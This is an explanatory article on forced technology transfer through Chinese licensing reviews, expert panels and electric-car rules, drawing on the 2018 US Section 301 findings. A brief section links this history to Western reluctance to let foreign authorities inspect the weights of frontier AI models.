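# Forced technology transfer through regulatory review in China, and Western resistance to foreign inspection of AI models

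## How a regulatory review can transfer technology

Forced technology transfer occurs when a company hands over technology or know-how because a government requires it or makes market access depend on it. Foreign companies and governments have long complained that China obtains technology this way, partly through regulatory review. Regulatory review here means any licence, approval, security review, certification or product test that a firm needs before it may operate or sell. The best-known statement of the complaint is a March 2018 report by the Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR). USTR wrote it under Section 301 of the US Trade Act of 1974, which lets the office act against unreasonable or discriminatory foreign practices that burden American commerce. A newer question is whether this history helps explain why Western AI developers and their governments resist letting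 foreign authorities examine AI models.

One company had to state the specific temperatures and pressures of its process equipment in a safety assessment it submitted to a Chinese approval agency. Most other countries generally ask only for ranges. The company considered details of that production process a trade secret, which keeps its commercial value and legal protection only while it stays confidential.

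The case comes from *Improving China's Licensing System* (2014), a paper by the US-China Business Council, an association of American companies active in China. The council based the paper on conversations with its members in manufacturing and named neither the company nor the agency. It judged that ranges would probably have been enough to assess safety, and that the specific figures would make it easier for a competitor to learn about the process. It did not report that any competitor had done so. The council's 2016 update, also titled *Improving China's Licensing System*, repeats the case in nearly the same words and does not say what happened afterwards.

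### Selling, conceding and disclosing

Technology transfer, in the broad sense, happens whenever technology or know-how passes from one organisation to another. Most of it is ordinary business. A firm licenses a patent, or runs a research project with a partner, on terms it negotiated and could have refused. Andrenelli, Gourdon and Moïsé (2019) studied 93 multinational companies in eight high-technology sectors for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). They found, in *International Technology Transfer Policies*, that research collaborations and licensing agreements were the most common direct arrangements.

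A firm may also concede technology to enter a market. Typically, a government admits a foreign manufacturer only through a joint venture, a company the manufacturer owns with a local partner, and expects the venture to receive the manufacturer's know-how. Because the foreign firm signs a contract, the transfer looks voluntary. Andrenelli and colleagues accept that such a firm consents to some degree, but argue that the obstacles it faces can still force its choice, especially where the market is central to its industry. They place policies on a continuum, based on how strongly the government compels the firm and how much control over its technology the firm loses. Some cases fall in the middle. For example, if every domestic producer gets cheap energy but a foreign producer gets it only by sharing technology, the foreign firm can decline the subsidy but may then be unable to compete.

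Disclosure to a reviewer requires no local partner, licence contract or payment. The firm hands over a document because an official wants it before signing an approval. The firm keeps its technology but loses control over who else knows about it. According to Andrenelli and colleagues, potentially any registration, certification or approval procedure can be used to transfer technology. Their example of a product-testing rule comes from Viet Nam, which in 2011 required telecommunications equipment to be tested in designated laboratories inside the country.

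Writers disagree about how much of this to call forced. Prudhomme (2018) noted that no universal definition exists and proposed one: systematic state measures, written or unwritten, that involve intellectual property, are meant to increase transfer from foreign to domestic firms, and weaken the foreign innovator's ability to profit from its invention. A single inspector who asks for too much would not meet this definition, because the measures must be both systematic and intended to increase transfer. The OECD study also covers measures that have the effect of compelling transfer, whatever their intent, but leaves out espionage, cyber-attacks and unauthorised reverse engineering. American officials have used the phrase more loosely. USTR's *2018 Report to Congress On China's WTO Compliance* (2019) includes market access restrictions, "the abuse of administrative processes", and cyber and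 physical theft among the ways in which China forcibly transfers technology. Theft and excessive application requirements call for different evidence and different remedies, so a general claim about forced transfer is of little use in assessing regulatory review unless it separates the two.

### Disclosure, passing on and use

A review can transfer technology only if the authority compels the firm to disclose something it would otherwise keep secret. The information must then reach a competitor or a security service that can use it.

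Disclosure is the easiest of these to document. Good evidence would be the regulation or form that requires the information, the agency's letter, or the outcome of an application that omitted it. Comparison with other countries also helps, which is why the detail about ranges matters in the temperature and pressure case. But most of the public evidence is testimony from unnamed firms. Andrenelli and colleagues note that companies may be reluctant to report such practices for fear of losing access to valuable markets. That is a fair reason for anonymity, and it means that a small number of public complaints does not show that incidents are rare. However, anonymity also prevents outsiders from checking the account or hearing the agency's side.

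Even a well-documented demand may not reflect policy. In another of the US-China Business Council's cases, a company that submitted a conceptual design had to attach every approval it had already obtained, including its occupational health paperwork and its power supply plan for the site. The attachments contained proprietary information and had no direct bearing on the decision. The council cites Article 31 of China's Administrative Licensing Law of 2004, which already barred authorities from asking for material unrelated to the licence. An official who asks anyway may be following an unwritten instruction or just collecting paperwork, and the request looks the same in both cases.

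Showing that the regulator passed information to a competitor is much harder. An investigator would want a record of who handled the file, a copy of it in a competitor's possession, a witness from inside the agency, or a court judgment. Observers usually have evidence only that the regulator had the opportunity. Andrenelli and colleagues think the state's role in the economy increases the risk, because a government that owns companies competing with the applicant can give them the information. Secrecy about what the regulator does with the designs it receives and weak legal protection for trade secrets also increase it. The US-China Business Council pointed out that the government could also release a trade secret lawfully if it judged that the "public interest" required it.

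When the reviewer is a competitor, disclosing information for the review also passes it to a rival. This can happen where an authority appoints an expert panel, a group of outside specialists who assess an application and may work for or with rival firms. In one of the council's cases, a local government put a vice president of a domestic company in the same sector on the panel reviewing an environmental impact assessment. The executive wanted a stake in the project and raised objections that delayed it. The council described this pressure for a share of the business but did not report that the executive passed any technical information to his employer. Panels of this kind became a main theme of the American findings in 2018.

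Several of the council's proposed remedies address this stage. It asked agencies to destroy sensitive material within a set period after the review, to sign mutual non-disclosure agreements with applicants, and to let applicants contest the appointment of a conflicted expert. It also noted that China's centrally administered state-owned enterprises already had rules protecting their trade secrets from public disclosure, and asked for the same protection for everyone else.

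The recipient must also be able to use what it receives. A list of temperatures and pressures is very useful to a firm that already runs similar equipment and cannot raise its yield, but of little use to one that has never built the plant. Economists call this ability to use outside knowledge absorptive capacity. Several of the developing-country studies that Andrenelli and colleagues reviewed found no significant spillover of knowledge from foreign investors to local firms, and identified a lack of absorptive capacity as a main reason. A study of Indonesian manufacturers between 1988 and 1996 found that firms that had increased their research spending did benefit from the presence of multinationals. These studies cover foreign investment in general, where local firms can also hire trained staff and watch how a factory runs, so they apply to regulatory files only by analogy. A file on its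 own should, if anything, be harder to learn from.

Proof that a competitor used information from a review would start with a product or process that resembles the applicant's and appears after the review. It would then have to rule out other explanations, such as the competitor's own research, a purchased licence, a hired engineer, or taking the product apart. A security service can use what it learns without making or selling anything. If it finds a flaw in a program's source code, the human-readable text from which the working software is built, it can exploit the flaw quietly, and outsiders may never learn where the knowledge came from.

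A trade investigator who wants to establish that a review transferred technology needs evidence for the whole chain. But a company deciding whether to file an application will reasonably act on the risk, because a leaked secret cannot be recovered and proof would come only after the loss. The council reported that companies may halt projects or withhold future investments in response. Because such caution can make sense even if no file has ever leaked, it is weak evidence that files do leak.

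### Why a reviewer may need a secret

Regulators everywhere ask for confidential information, and they often need it to do their work. An official assessing a chemical plant's safety needs to know the temperatures and pressures at which the equipment will run. The top of the range is often enough, since a vessel that holds at the highest pressure will hold at lower ones, and this supports the council's view that ranges would have sufficed. But some reactions become unstable within a narrow band, and an engineer might have good reason to ask for their exact operating values. The council did not identify the process, so an outside reader cannot tell which kind it was. The council also represents the applicants, so it has an interest in saying that ranges were enough.

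The same difficulty is greater with software. A government that installs foreign equipment in its telephone network or banks may want to know whether the code contains a serious flaw or a hidden means of access, and tests from the outside can miss both. Reading the source code is a more thorough check, but it also exposes what is often a software company's most valuable asset, which is why Andrenelli and colleagues put source code requirements among the measures that cause most concern. Expert panels also have a legitimate purpose. Chinese law requires them for inspecting and testing equipment and products that directly concern public security, health and safety, and the people who understand a specialised technology tend to work in the industry that uses it.

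An authority can require a company to disclose secrets without abusing the review. Andrenelli and colleagues propose asking whether it demands more than it needs to verify that a product meets a legitimate objective such as public safety or security. Foreign businesses broadly accept this principle. The council wrote that companies are willing to share information that is necessary for the licence and directly related to it. The dispute is over who decides what is necessary. One way to judge is to compare the authority's demands with practice in other countries. Comparing them with the treatment of domestic applicants is a weaker test, because a rule that makes every firm reveal its designs can still force a transfer, and the firms with the most advanced technology lose the most.

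### What China had promised before 2018

China accepted a legal limit on these practices when it joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2001. The terms were unusually detailed. In its report *World Trade Organization*, the US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, counted nearly 700 individual commitments on how China would reform its trade regime. The most relevant one here is in section 7.3 of the Protocol annexed to the WTO's *Accession of the People's Republic of China* (2001). China promised to ensure that import licences, and any other approval for importation or investment, "is not conditioned on" performance requirements of any kind, including "the transfer of technology". The promise covers both national and sub-national authorities, so Beijing is still responsible if a provincial office breaks it.

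Section 7.3 fits the joint venture bargain better than it fits the safety assessment. An authority that tells a manufacturer to share its designs or stay out has set exactly the kind of condition the section forbids. An agency that wants exact pressures can reply that it requires only a complete safety file and has not asked for a transfer. The section also covers approvals to import and invest, so it applies less clearly to a permit for equipment in a plant that already has its investment approval. Other parts of the Protocol fill some of the gap. Section 13.3 allows China to apply conformity assessments, the tests and certifications that products undergo, to imported goods only to determine whether they comply with technical regulations and standards. Another provision guarantees firms an appeal against administrative decisions "without penalty", but this is of limited help to a firm that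 fears informal retaliation. None of these clauses specifies how much a reviewer may ask to see.

China made later promises in talks with the United States. In its Section 301 report, USTR counted at least eight occasions since 2010 on which China had committed not to make market access depend on technology transfer. This shows that the United States kept raising the issue, but it does not by itself show a breach, since a government that denies a practice can easily promise again not to engage in it. In its February 2019 report to Congress, however, USTR listed forced transfer first in a sample of commitments that China had not fulfilled. China banned the practice by law in 2019 and made further commitments to the United States in the Phase One trade agreement of 2020. Compliance is still disputed, and according to the National Law Review, a Section 301 investigation opened in October 2025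 concerns whether China has fully implemented that agreement.

### From chemical plants to AI models

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Its weights are the learned numbers that make it up, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. Model inspection is an authority's examination of a model, which can range from sending test questions to reading the weights and the developer's internal documents. When a developer publishes the weights, outsiders can examine them freely, an advantage that *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) counts as a form of governance. When the weights are private, inspection can require information that is risky to share. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) puts weights and other technical records in the class of information with the highest security risk, even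 for a company's own auditors, who need them to give assurance about the model. Evaluators who work for several developers could also inadvertently carry know-how from one to another, a risk that *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) treats as manageable with technical, legal and physical safeguards.

How far does the Chinese record explain why Western AI developers and governments resist foreign inspection of their models? Is inspecting a model enough like reviewing a chemical plant or a piece of software for the comparison to hold?

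## The 2018 US findings on licensing and expert panels

On 14 August 2017 President Donald Trump instructed USTR to consider investigating Chinese practices that might harm American innovation and intellectual property. Four days later USTR opened a Section 301 investigation based on four allegations. The first was that China used "opaque and discretionary administrative approval processes", joint venture requirements, government purchasing and limits on foreign shareholdings to make American companies hand over technology. The others were that China denied American companies market-based terms when they licensed technology, directed the purchase of American companies to obtain their technology, and supported intrusions into commercial computer networks.

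Under Section 301, a practice is unreasonable if it is unfair and inequitable, even if it violates no international legal right of the United States. Discrimination includes treating American goods, services or investments worse than local ones. These standards concern how China treated American companies, so USTR could meet them without showing where the companies' secrets went. An official who makes a permit depend on trade secrets the review does not need is acting unfairly whether or not a competitor ever sees them. A finding against China under Section 301 therefore does not establish that its regulators passed on any secrets. USTR also collected the evidence, judged it and recommended the response, which are roles a court would separate.

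USTR received about 70 written submissions and held a public hearing in Washington on 10 October 2017. American businesses were divided. Insurance Journal's *It's Complicated* (2017) reported that some groups thought China was improving its enforcement of intellectual property rights on its own and urged the administration to negotiate rather than punish. The US-China Business Council, whose interviews with members provided much of the evidence on expert panels, also preferred negotiation. Its written submission, *Section 301 Investigation* (2017), called technology transfer requirements an acute concern for companies in key sectors, but asked for changes to Chinese policy rather than penalties alone. The council represented the applicants but was not arguing for tariffs. It weakened the case for them by acknowledging that some requests for technology were part of commercial bargaining and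 that companies could sometimes fend them off.

### From application to approval

USTR devoted about nine pages of its March 2018 report to administrative approvals. It began with the number a foreign investor needed, because each approval gave an official an opportunity to ask for something. The US-China Business Council's *Licensing Challenges and Best Practices in China* (2014) reproduces the law firm Sidley Austin's outline of the more than 20 steps for setting up a wholly foreign-owned factory. The environmental impact assessment took an estimated 90 to 120 days, the energy consumption assessment 60 days, and the inspections for safety, fire and occupational disease 30 to 60 days. The investor also needed the Development and Reform Commission to approve the project and the Ministry of Commerce to approve the company, at about 20 working days each, and a series of permits for land, planning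 and construction.

Most of these steps, such as registering for tax or reserving a company name, reveal almost nothing to a competitor. The sensitive information is in the safety, environmental and energy assessments, whose reports could cover the project's costs and revenue, main operations, equipment specifications, capacity, raw materials and energy use. An environmental official needs some of this, since nobody can estimate a factory's emissions without knowing what goes into it and how much it produces. It is less clear why a safety or environmental reviewer would need to know the expected revenue. A competitor who obtained all the assessments could work out what the factory made, with which equipment and at roughly what cost. Attaching every earlier approval to a new application increases this risk, because it puts the separate disclosures into a single file.

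USTR also said that vague rules gave officials wide discretion. Companies interviewed by the US-China Business Council said that local government websites listed the standard documents and then required "other" documents without explaining what those were. When the rules did name a subject, they often didn't specify how much detail the applicant had to provide, so the same application could be treated differently each time. This discretion means an official can ask for a trade secret and describe it as part of the application.

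The same latitude can also cause confusion. After the Ministry of Commerce approved one company's document, the local Administration of Industry and Commerce told the company to change it. The company thought the law would require the ministry to review any change. It spoke repeatedly with both offices, and the ministry eventually allowed the change without a second review. The local office then said it did not need the revised document. As far as the company could tell, nobody was trying to obtain technology. Some of the council's interviewees believed that China had designed the entire approval system to extract confidential details. The council found the suspicion understandable but called it "perhaps unlikely". USTR did not have to settle whether the system was designed for that purpose, because individual officials can abuse it even if it wasn't. The question matters more for deciding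 whether forced transfer was national policy.

To be discriminatory, a practice had to treat American companies worse than Chinese ones. The US-China Business Council told USTR that Chinese authorities often ran separate approval processes for domestic and foreign companies, and argued that this created opportunities for improper requests, but it acknowledged that Chinese companies might face the same types of requirements. In the council's 2013 survey, about half of respondents said their Chinese competitors did not have the same licensing problems, though foreign companies see only part of what their competitors submit.

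### Demands without a paper trail

USTR found that officials often made their demands for technology orally, in meetings or as informal guidance, and put nothing in writing. This left companies with no decision to appeal and no letter to show their own governments. It also helps explain why the seven-month investigation produced so few Chinese documents that explicitly asked for technology.

Interviewees described to the US-China Business Council a process in which informal pressure would be easy to apply. Several could not find out why their applications had stalled, and one sent an employee to wait outside a government office and catch the responsible officials during their breaks. Another company suggested that officials withheld the reasons for delays because applicants could challenge them, and blamed holidays or misplaced paperwork instead. A joint venture that wanted to become wholly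 foreign-owned heard nothing from a central agency for more than six months. When it finally got a meeting, the agency attributed the delay to personnel changes and approved the application soon afterwards. The council did not report that officials in any of these cases asked for technology in return for a faster review.

The lack of documents is consistent with officials making their demands orally, but also with their making no demands at all. Notes that a company took at the meeting would help show which happened, as would matching accounts from companies that had dealt with the same office without knowing of each other. Without such evidence, the finding depends on how much one trusts many similar complaints from people who wanted to remain anonymous. The complaints agree on how the pressure worked, but they come from companies that belong to the same associations and talk to one another,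 so the accounts may not be independent.

In a joint venture, the foreign company might never hear the demand from an official, because the local partner often acted as the applicant and handled contact with the authority. Some American companies told the council that their partners resisted including them in these discussions, saying that the partners' own relationship with officials was sufficient. The partner then asked for sensitive information, saying the government wanted it, but sometimes could not produce anything in writing when the American company asked to see the requirement. One partner said that the venture was "behind in the approval process" and needed more information to catch up, though the American company did not think the information was necessary.

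An official may have made this request, or the partner may have exaggerated a smaller one or invented it. The American company could not find out which, and a potential competitor got the technology in all three cases. If the partner invented the request, it took advantage of its control over the application. USTR could still hold the Chinese government partly responsible in sectors where it required foreign companies to take a local partner. But this kind of transfer shows much more about the effects of joint venture rules than about what reviewers do with the files they receive.

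Wholly foreign-owned companies could also lose direct contact with the government. One company with years of experience in China had to hire an agent recommended by the local government. The agent mostly delivered documents that the company had prepared itself, which the government refused to accept from the company directly. The council presented this as an unnecessary cost, but it also meant that another outsider handled the application.

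### Competitors on expert panels

Chinese authorities could convene an expert panel for an environmental, safety, energy or occupational health assessment, or for project approval. According to the US-China Business Council, a panel usually had at least five members. The authority was supposed to draw them at random from a database of people with suitable academic and professional qualifications. The panel read the company's report, typically exchanged several rounds of comments with the company, and gave the authority a written opinion. Applicants often had to pay the experts' travel costs and daily fees. No rule set the amounts, and one company based its payments on what it considered common sense. American companies worried that the payments could expose them to prosecution under the US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which prohibits bribing foreign officials.

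A random draw should make it hard to place a competitor on a particular panel, but competitors can still be drawn if they are in the database, and in a narrow field many of the qualified people will work for competing firms. USTR was also concerned about scholars with ties to competitors, whose interests are harder to spot than an executive's. The draw does not seem to have been entirely random either. The council wrote that regulators tended to nominate people from competing Chinese companies, and its members said that good relations with a local government could influence who was appointed. The informality that foreign companies complained about could sometimes help them too. One council member said it had managed to recommend an expert who helped to counter a hostile panelist.

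Companies had no formal right to object to panel members with a conflict of interest. China's Bidding and Tendering Law already barred anyone with an interest in a project from the committee that assesses the bids, and the US-China Business Council asked for a similar rule for expert panels. Without one, the company that found a rival's vice president on its panel had no procedure for removing him and had to deal with his demand for a stake in its project on its own.

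Another of the council's cases is closer to forced technology transfer. Nearly a year after an authority approved a company's environmental impact assessment, an expert on the panel required the company to disclose operating details of one of its technology systems. The agency said this could affect future projects planned in the region. The panel doubted the system would perform as the company claimed, even though it had met US Environmental Protection Agency standards. It told the company to install a more complex, more costly and unproven system instead. To defend its technology, the company had to give the panel design details it considered trade secrets.

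The timing is the most suspicious part, since a panel that needed the details for its assessment would normally have asked for them before the approval. The agency's mention of future projects also put pressure on the company, whether or not anyone intended it as a threat. But the panel may have had real doubts about the equipment and wanted to check the design, because a system that meets American standards could perform differently with other raw materials or operating conditions. The council did not say what the system was or who the experts worked for. The case therefore supports the claim that a panel compelled a company to reveal secrets, but leaves open whether a competitor received them.

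Some disputes with panels were misunderstandings. One panel's method of calculating energy use put a company over the government quota, and the local energy authority wrote to the panel to confirm that the company was within the limit. Other disputes were more troubling because experts could ask for information that had little to do with the decision, and no clear rule required anyone to destroy it afterwards. The government also required other bodies involved in licensing, such as local design institutes, to keep a version of the information permanently. A leak could therefore happen years after the approval, when the applicant would find it very hard to connect the two.

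Some companies found ways to disclose less. One told local officials early and repeatedly that only its American headquarters could release certain information, and reported that the officials then asked for significantly less. Another persuaded an authority to remove sensitive passages from the documents it would release to the public, up to two or three sentences per page. A third had the administrative committees of industrial parks sign non-disclosure agreements before it launched a project. If an agency accepts less information than it requested and still approves the project, it probably did not need everything it had requested. These examples also show that companies could negotiate the demands, at least if they were large and had experienced staff and projects that the local government wanted.

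### The evidence behind the finding

Most of the detailed evidence comes from unnamed companies, and the same company can appear in several documents. For example, several documents repeat one company's account of a safety assessment in which it had to state exact temperatures and pressures. The council interviewed 19 member companies in August 2013 and described the case in January 2014, writing that the company needed to provide only ranges in every other country where it operated. In March 2014 the council weakened this to most other countries, and in 2016 it repeated the case. USTR then quoted the example in its own report, but with the words "range information", which obscures the company's complaint that the agency would not accept ranges. A reader who saw all these versions might think that many firms had reported the same demand.

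The US-China Business Council's general description of expert panels was also old by the time USTR used it. In 2017 the council told USTR that panel experts had unlimited authority to ask for information, in nearly the same words it had used in March 2014. The problem may well have persisted, but the repeated wording doesn't show that the council had checked. Between the two statements, the US-China Business Council (2016) interviewed more than 30 companies and reported that licensing had improved somewhat over five years, though significant difficulties remained.

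Trade associations nevertheless hear from firms in different industries and provinces, so they can tell, as a single company cannot, whether a complaint is common among their members. But outsiders cannot check the individual accounts. The council's submission is therefore reasonable evidence that firms regarded panels as a risk and that authorities demanded a great deal of detail. It is weaker evidence that panel members passed secrets to competitors, since it mainly shows that they had the opportunity.

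USTR also cited a law-firm study and European research from 2007. A study of this kind is most useful on disclosure, because lawyers who work on applications know which rules leave room for discretion and how officials tend to use it. The European research predates Trump's presidency by a decade and comes from outside the United States, which makes it difficult to dismiss the whole complaint as a pretext for tariffs. However, it cannot show how a licensing office behaved in 2017, and neither source would prove a leak unless it traced a particular company's information to a particular recipient.

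The evidence on cybersecurity reviews was weaker still. USTR mainly recorded companies' fears about what draft rules would require, including the disclosure of source code, and much less about what reviewers had already obtained. China's Cybersecurity Law had taken effect only in June 2017, and the US-China Business Council was still asking for changes to pending regulations that September. Companies had good reason to object while they could still influence the rules. But the drafts didn't show that any technology had been transferred, and China could still narrow the wording or apply the rules more lightly than companies expected.

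### The reply of the Chinese associations

Chinese trade associations disputed the allegation at the October hearing. They argued that no Chinese law required foreign companies to transfer technology, and that companies that did so had signed voluntary agreements for commercial reasons. One speaker was Xu Chen, chairman of the China General Chamber of Commerce-USA, which represents Chinese businesses in the United States. Xu was also president and chief executive of Bank of China USA, part of a state-controlled Chinese bank. The chamber's *CGCC Participates in Public Hearing on Section 301 Investigation of China* described his testimony as speaking up for the rights and interests of Chinese enterprises in the United States. American officials questioned the Chinese witnesses closely. According to Inside U.S. Trade's *U.S. officials grill Chinese business representatives at 301 hearing*, most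 of the other witnesses believed, to varying degrees, that the Chinese government pressured foreign companies to hand over technology.

USTR rejected the associations' argument because it addressed only the written law, while the allegation was that officials applied pressure informally, through approvals they could delay or refuse. USTR also did not accept that signing an agreement made it voluntary if the company needed the deal to enter the market. The US-China Business Council took a similar view of sectors where the law required a Chinese partner.

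China's licensing law prohibited officials from demanding unrelated information, but companies reported such demands anyway, so the law's existence does not show that the demands never happened. That does not prove officials made them, and the Chinese associations could not have produced a document showing that no official had ever made an oral demand. A better test would have been to give Chinese agencies the details of specific cases and ask them to respond, but companies would have had to identify themselves to the authorities they feared.

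The associations had a stronger point about voluntary transfer than USTR's reply suggests. The council itself estimated that roughly three-quarters of foreign investment in China went into wholly foreign-owned facilities and subsidiaries, where a company can use its technology without giving it to a partner. Joint venture pressure was not the main risk for these companies, but they still had to submit safety and environmental files. A licence contract could hardly explain why a reviewer wanted a trade secret that the review did not require.

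### DuPont and the November 2018 update

USTR concluded in a November 2018 update to its findings that the pressure to transfer technology continued, although China had relaxed some limits on foreign ownership, including for electric vehicle makers. Voice of America quoted Robert Lighthizer, the US Trade Representative, as saying that China had "not fundamentally altered" its practices.

The update also linked the complaint to a well-known company, the American chemical maker DuPont, drawing on a Wall Street Journal investigation from September 2018. DuPont suspected that a former Chinese partner was obtaining its technology, and had spent more than a year in arbitration trying to stop it. Twenty investigators from China's antitrust authority arrived at DuPont's Shanghai offices in December 2017. According to people briefed on the raid, the investigators stayed for four days, demanded passwords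 to the company's worldwide research network, printed documents and took computers.

This account is more specific than any of the council's anonymous cases, with a named company, a date, a place and an authority that could be asked for its side. It still relied on unnamed people, and it does not show that investigators gave DuPont's research to the former partner, who was already suspected of the leak before they arrived. An antitrust raid also differs from a licence application because the authority comes to the company and can take material that an application would not require. An authority may have legitimate reasons to search a company's computers in a competition case, but access to a global research network is much harder to justify unless the suspected conduct involved the research itself. The raid also came during a dispute with a Chinese company, which made DuPont's position worse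 whatever the investigators intended.

The newspaper had interviewed dozens of company and government officials in both countries. Besides antitrust investigations, it described pressure on joint venture partners, the use of local courts against American patents, and regulatory panels whose experts might pass trade secrets to Chinese competitors. USTR used this reporting to support its view that the practices were continuing. The update added another source for the panel risk that companies had described since 2013, but it did not trace a secret from a panel member to a competitor's product.

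### The determination and the tariffs

USTR had already found on 22 March 2018 that China's practices under all four allegations were unreasonable or discriminatory and burdened or restricted US commerce. USTR said an interagency team had estimated the damage to the United States at $50 billion a year, based on a three-year average. That estimate covered the practices together and did not separate out companies' losses from licensing or expert panels.

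Trump responded the same day with a memorandum. It directed USTR to determine whether to raise tariffs on Chinese goods and to bring a case at the WTO, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tricks of the Trade* (2018). The WTO case covered China's rules on technology licensing contracts but not the administrative approvals. This may be because a published regulation is easier to challenge at the WTO than something an official said in a meeting.

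The United States could impose tariffs without such a case. It began collecting them in July 2018, at first under a plan covering $50 billion of Chinese imports a year. By the November update, they applied to $250 billion.

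## Licences for electric cars and cloud computing

If the published conditions for a licence already oblige a foreign company to share technology, officials don't need to ask for it in a meeting. USTR's March 2018 report collected complaints about two such licences, one for making electric cars and one for running data centres. Anyone can check what the published conditions required, which is impossible with an oral demand. On their face, both licences concerned only what kind of company the holder had to be or what it had to know. They put pressure on foreign companies because China also limited foreign ownership.

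### The conditions for making electric cars

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) decides who may make cars in China. MIIT's *新能源汽车生产企业及产品准入管理规则* (2009) set the conditions for makers of "new energy vehicles", a category that then included hybrid, battery-electric and fuel-cell cars. A maker had to show that it could design and develop such vehicles as well as build them. An annex, which USTR cited in 2018, specified that the maker had to hold intellectual property in at least one of three core technologies: batteries, drive systems or control systems.

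Each model also needed approval. The company had to explain the principles behind any new technology, with supporting evidence, and submit technical specifications for the power, drive and control systems. It had to apply again if it later changed the technical design or the source of the technology. A committee of experts appointed by MIIT sorted technologies into three stages of maturity. Companies could make cars with the least mature technologies only in small batches, and those cars could be used only in approved areas under constant monitoring.

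MIIT's *新能源汽车生产企业及产品准入管理规定* (2017) replaced these rules on 1 July 2017. Its first annex, *新能源汽车生产企业准入审查要求*, listed 17 requirements for manufacturers, eight of them pass-or-fail. One of the eight required the maker to "understand and master" the technology for developing and manufacturing its vehicles. This included the control system, which is the electronics and software that coordinate the battery, motor and other parts. The maker had to master the system's control strategy, hardware and software design, possible failures, and testing and calibration methods. Another pass-or-fail item required the maker to have the tools for this work, including software for designing circuit boards and generating code. The maker also had to keep a database of drawings, specifications and design calculations for the vehicle and its control system.

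The annex required less information about other components. If the maker did not own the intellectual property in a part, the database needed to contain only the part's interfaces, dimensions and required performance. A maker could therefore probably buy a sealed battery pack from a supplier without learning how to make one, but it could hardly do the same with the control system.

The 2017 rule was broader than its predecessor because it covered the complete vehicle rather than one technology of the maker's choice. But it was looser in one respect, since a company can master a technology under a licence without owning it. The foreign company could therefore keep its patents and copyrights. A licence gave less protection to know-how, which engineers remember and can use in their next project.

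A company that failed the review had two months to correct the problems. If it failed again, it had to wait six months before reapplying. MIIT commissioned an outside body to assemble an expert panel, which read the documents and could visit the factory. The ministry had 20 working days to decide, or 30 with an extension, not counting the time the panel took.

### Why the ownership cap mattered

The rules applied to both Chinese and foreign car makers. A Chinese company could meet them through its own research and keep the results. A foreign company had to apply through a joint venture, because China capped foreign ownership of a car maker at 50 percent. The joint venture had to submit proof of how much its foreign and Chinese shareholders each owned.

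The joint venture itself therefore had to understand the technology and hold the drawings. The foreign parent's engineers abroad might know all of it, but the rule required the venture to have the knowledge too. Once it did, the Chinese partner's staff could work with designs that the foreign company had kept to itself. With half the shares, the foreign company could usually block a decision it disliked but could not run the venture as it wished. The partner might also make competing cars under its own brand.

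The published rules are good evidence that foreign companies had to put technology into a business they did not control. They do not show that a Chinese partner took the drawings back to its own factories, or that its cars improved as a result. The joint venture would have the technology even if no one on the review panel leaked anything.

MIIT had a plausible safety reason for wanting makers to understand their cars. The 2017 annex required them to quickly find the cause of serious shared defects and decide which vehicles to recall. A factory that only assembled a foreign design might have to wait for engineers overseas to diagnose a fault. But a contract guaranteeing the parent company's help could have removed much of this risk without moving the design work to the joint venture.

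Chinese officials also stated an industrial goal. "We have to break through and master the core technologies," Chen Jiachang, an official at the Ministry of Science and Technology, told an industry conference in 2011. His remark makes it hard to explain the access rules by safety alone, but it does not prove that they were meant to extract technology from foreigners, since a country can also master a technology through its own research.

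### The Chevrolet Volt

Chen's remark appears in Eco-Business' *Hybrid in a trade squeeze*, a September 2011 New York Times report that the site republished. The report was mainly about General Motors (GM), which planned to start selling its Chevrolet Volt plug-in hybrid in China by the end of that year. GM officials said the Chinese government would not let the car qualify for subsidies of up to $19,300 unless the company transferred the engineering secrets of one of its three main technologies to a joint venture with a Chinese car maker.

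The technologies were electric motors, electronic controls and power storage, which closely match the list in the 2009 access rules. But GM planned to import the Volt from Michigan, so it did not need a licence to make the car in China. The condition came from a draft subsidy policy that the government had circulated to Chinese and foreign car makers. The government was therefore pursuing the same aim through subsidies instead of licences.

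GM could refuse and still sell the car, but at a heavy disadvantage. The subsidy was worth nearly half of the Volt's American list price of $41,000, and Chinese-made electric cars such as BYD's e6 already qualified for it. The OECD study describes a similar case, in which a foreign producer can get cheap energy only by sharing technology. At least five trade experts told the newspaper that the condition could violate WTO rules. China's commerce ministry did not answer the newspaper's questions.

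GM kept asking for the subsidy without the transfer. Ford planned to accept the condition once it began selling electric cars in China, according to Nancy Gioia, its director of global electrification strategy. She also gave ordinary business reasons for making the technology there, such as avoiding currency swings and trade friction. Ford's main partner was the civilian car business of a large contractor to the Chinese military. Nissan decided not to bring its electric Leaf to China, saying only that the market was not "suitable". Instead, it planned a Chinese-brand electric car with its partner Dongfeng.

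Ford's answer makes forced transfers difficult to count. A company that would have made motors in China anyway may still sign a technology transfer agreement only because of the subsidy condition. Its executives may not know which reason was decisive, and they have little to gain from saying publicly that officials forced them.

Later that September, GM agreed to develop electric cars with its main Chinese partner, SAIC. Fox News reported that it was unclear whether Chinese pressure had led to the agreement. GM's vice chairman, Steve Girsky, insisted that there would be no direct transfer of technology, according to WardsAuto, but hinted that GM would consider whether parts of its existing electric technology suited the new cars. The partners planned to sell the cars through their joint venture and under SAIC's own brand, so SAIC would be able to use the jointly developed design in its own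 products, even if the design contained nothing from the Volt.

Girsky also said that China had never asked for the Volt's technology. The blog post *General Motors is developing an electric vehicle in China* (2011) compared his denial with the American press reports. The blogger, who had covered GM in China for about ten years, thought that officials might well have pressed for foreign technology, but also described the company as "obsequious" towards the government. Girsky had reason to be tactful while announcing a project with a state-owned partner. His statement could also be literally true if the government never approached GM individually and only circulated a draft that applied to every car maker.

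In the Volt case, GM's own officials and a policy that other companies had also seen therefore provide decent evidence of a demand, but they do not show that GM handed over the car's technology. GM's agreement with SAIC shows that the two companies intended to share new electric car technology, but GM may have had commercial reasons for doing so.

### The end of the cap and the 2020 revision

China ended the foreign ownership cap for makers of electric cars in 2018, commercial vehicles in 2020 and other passenger cars in 2022. Tesla built a wholly owned factory in Shanghai and began delivering cars from it at the end of 2019. USTR later wrote that the American tariffs "appear to have encouraged" China to drop joint venture requirements in certain sectors. But China announced the electric car change in April 2018, after USTR's finding and before the first tariffs took effect, so the tariffs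 could have influenced that decision only as a threat.

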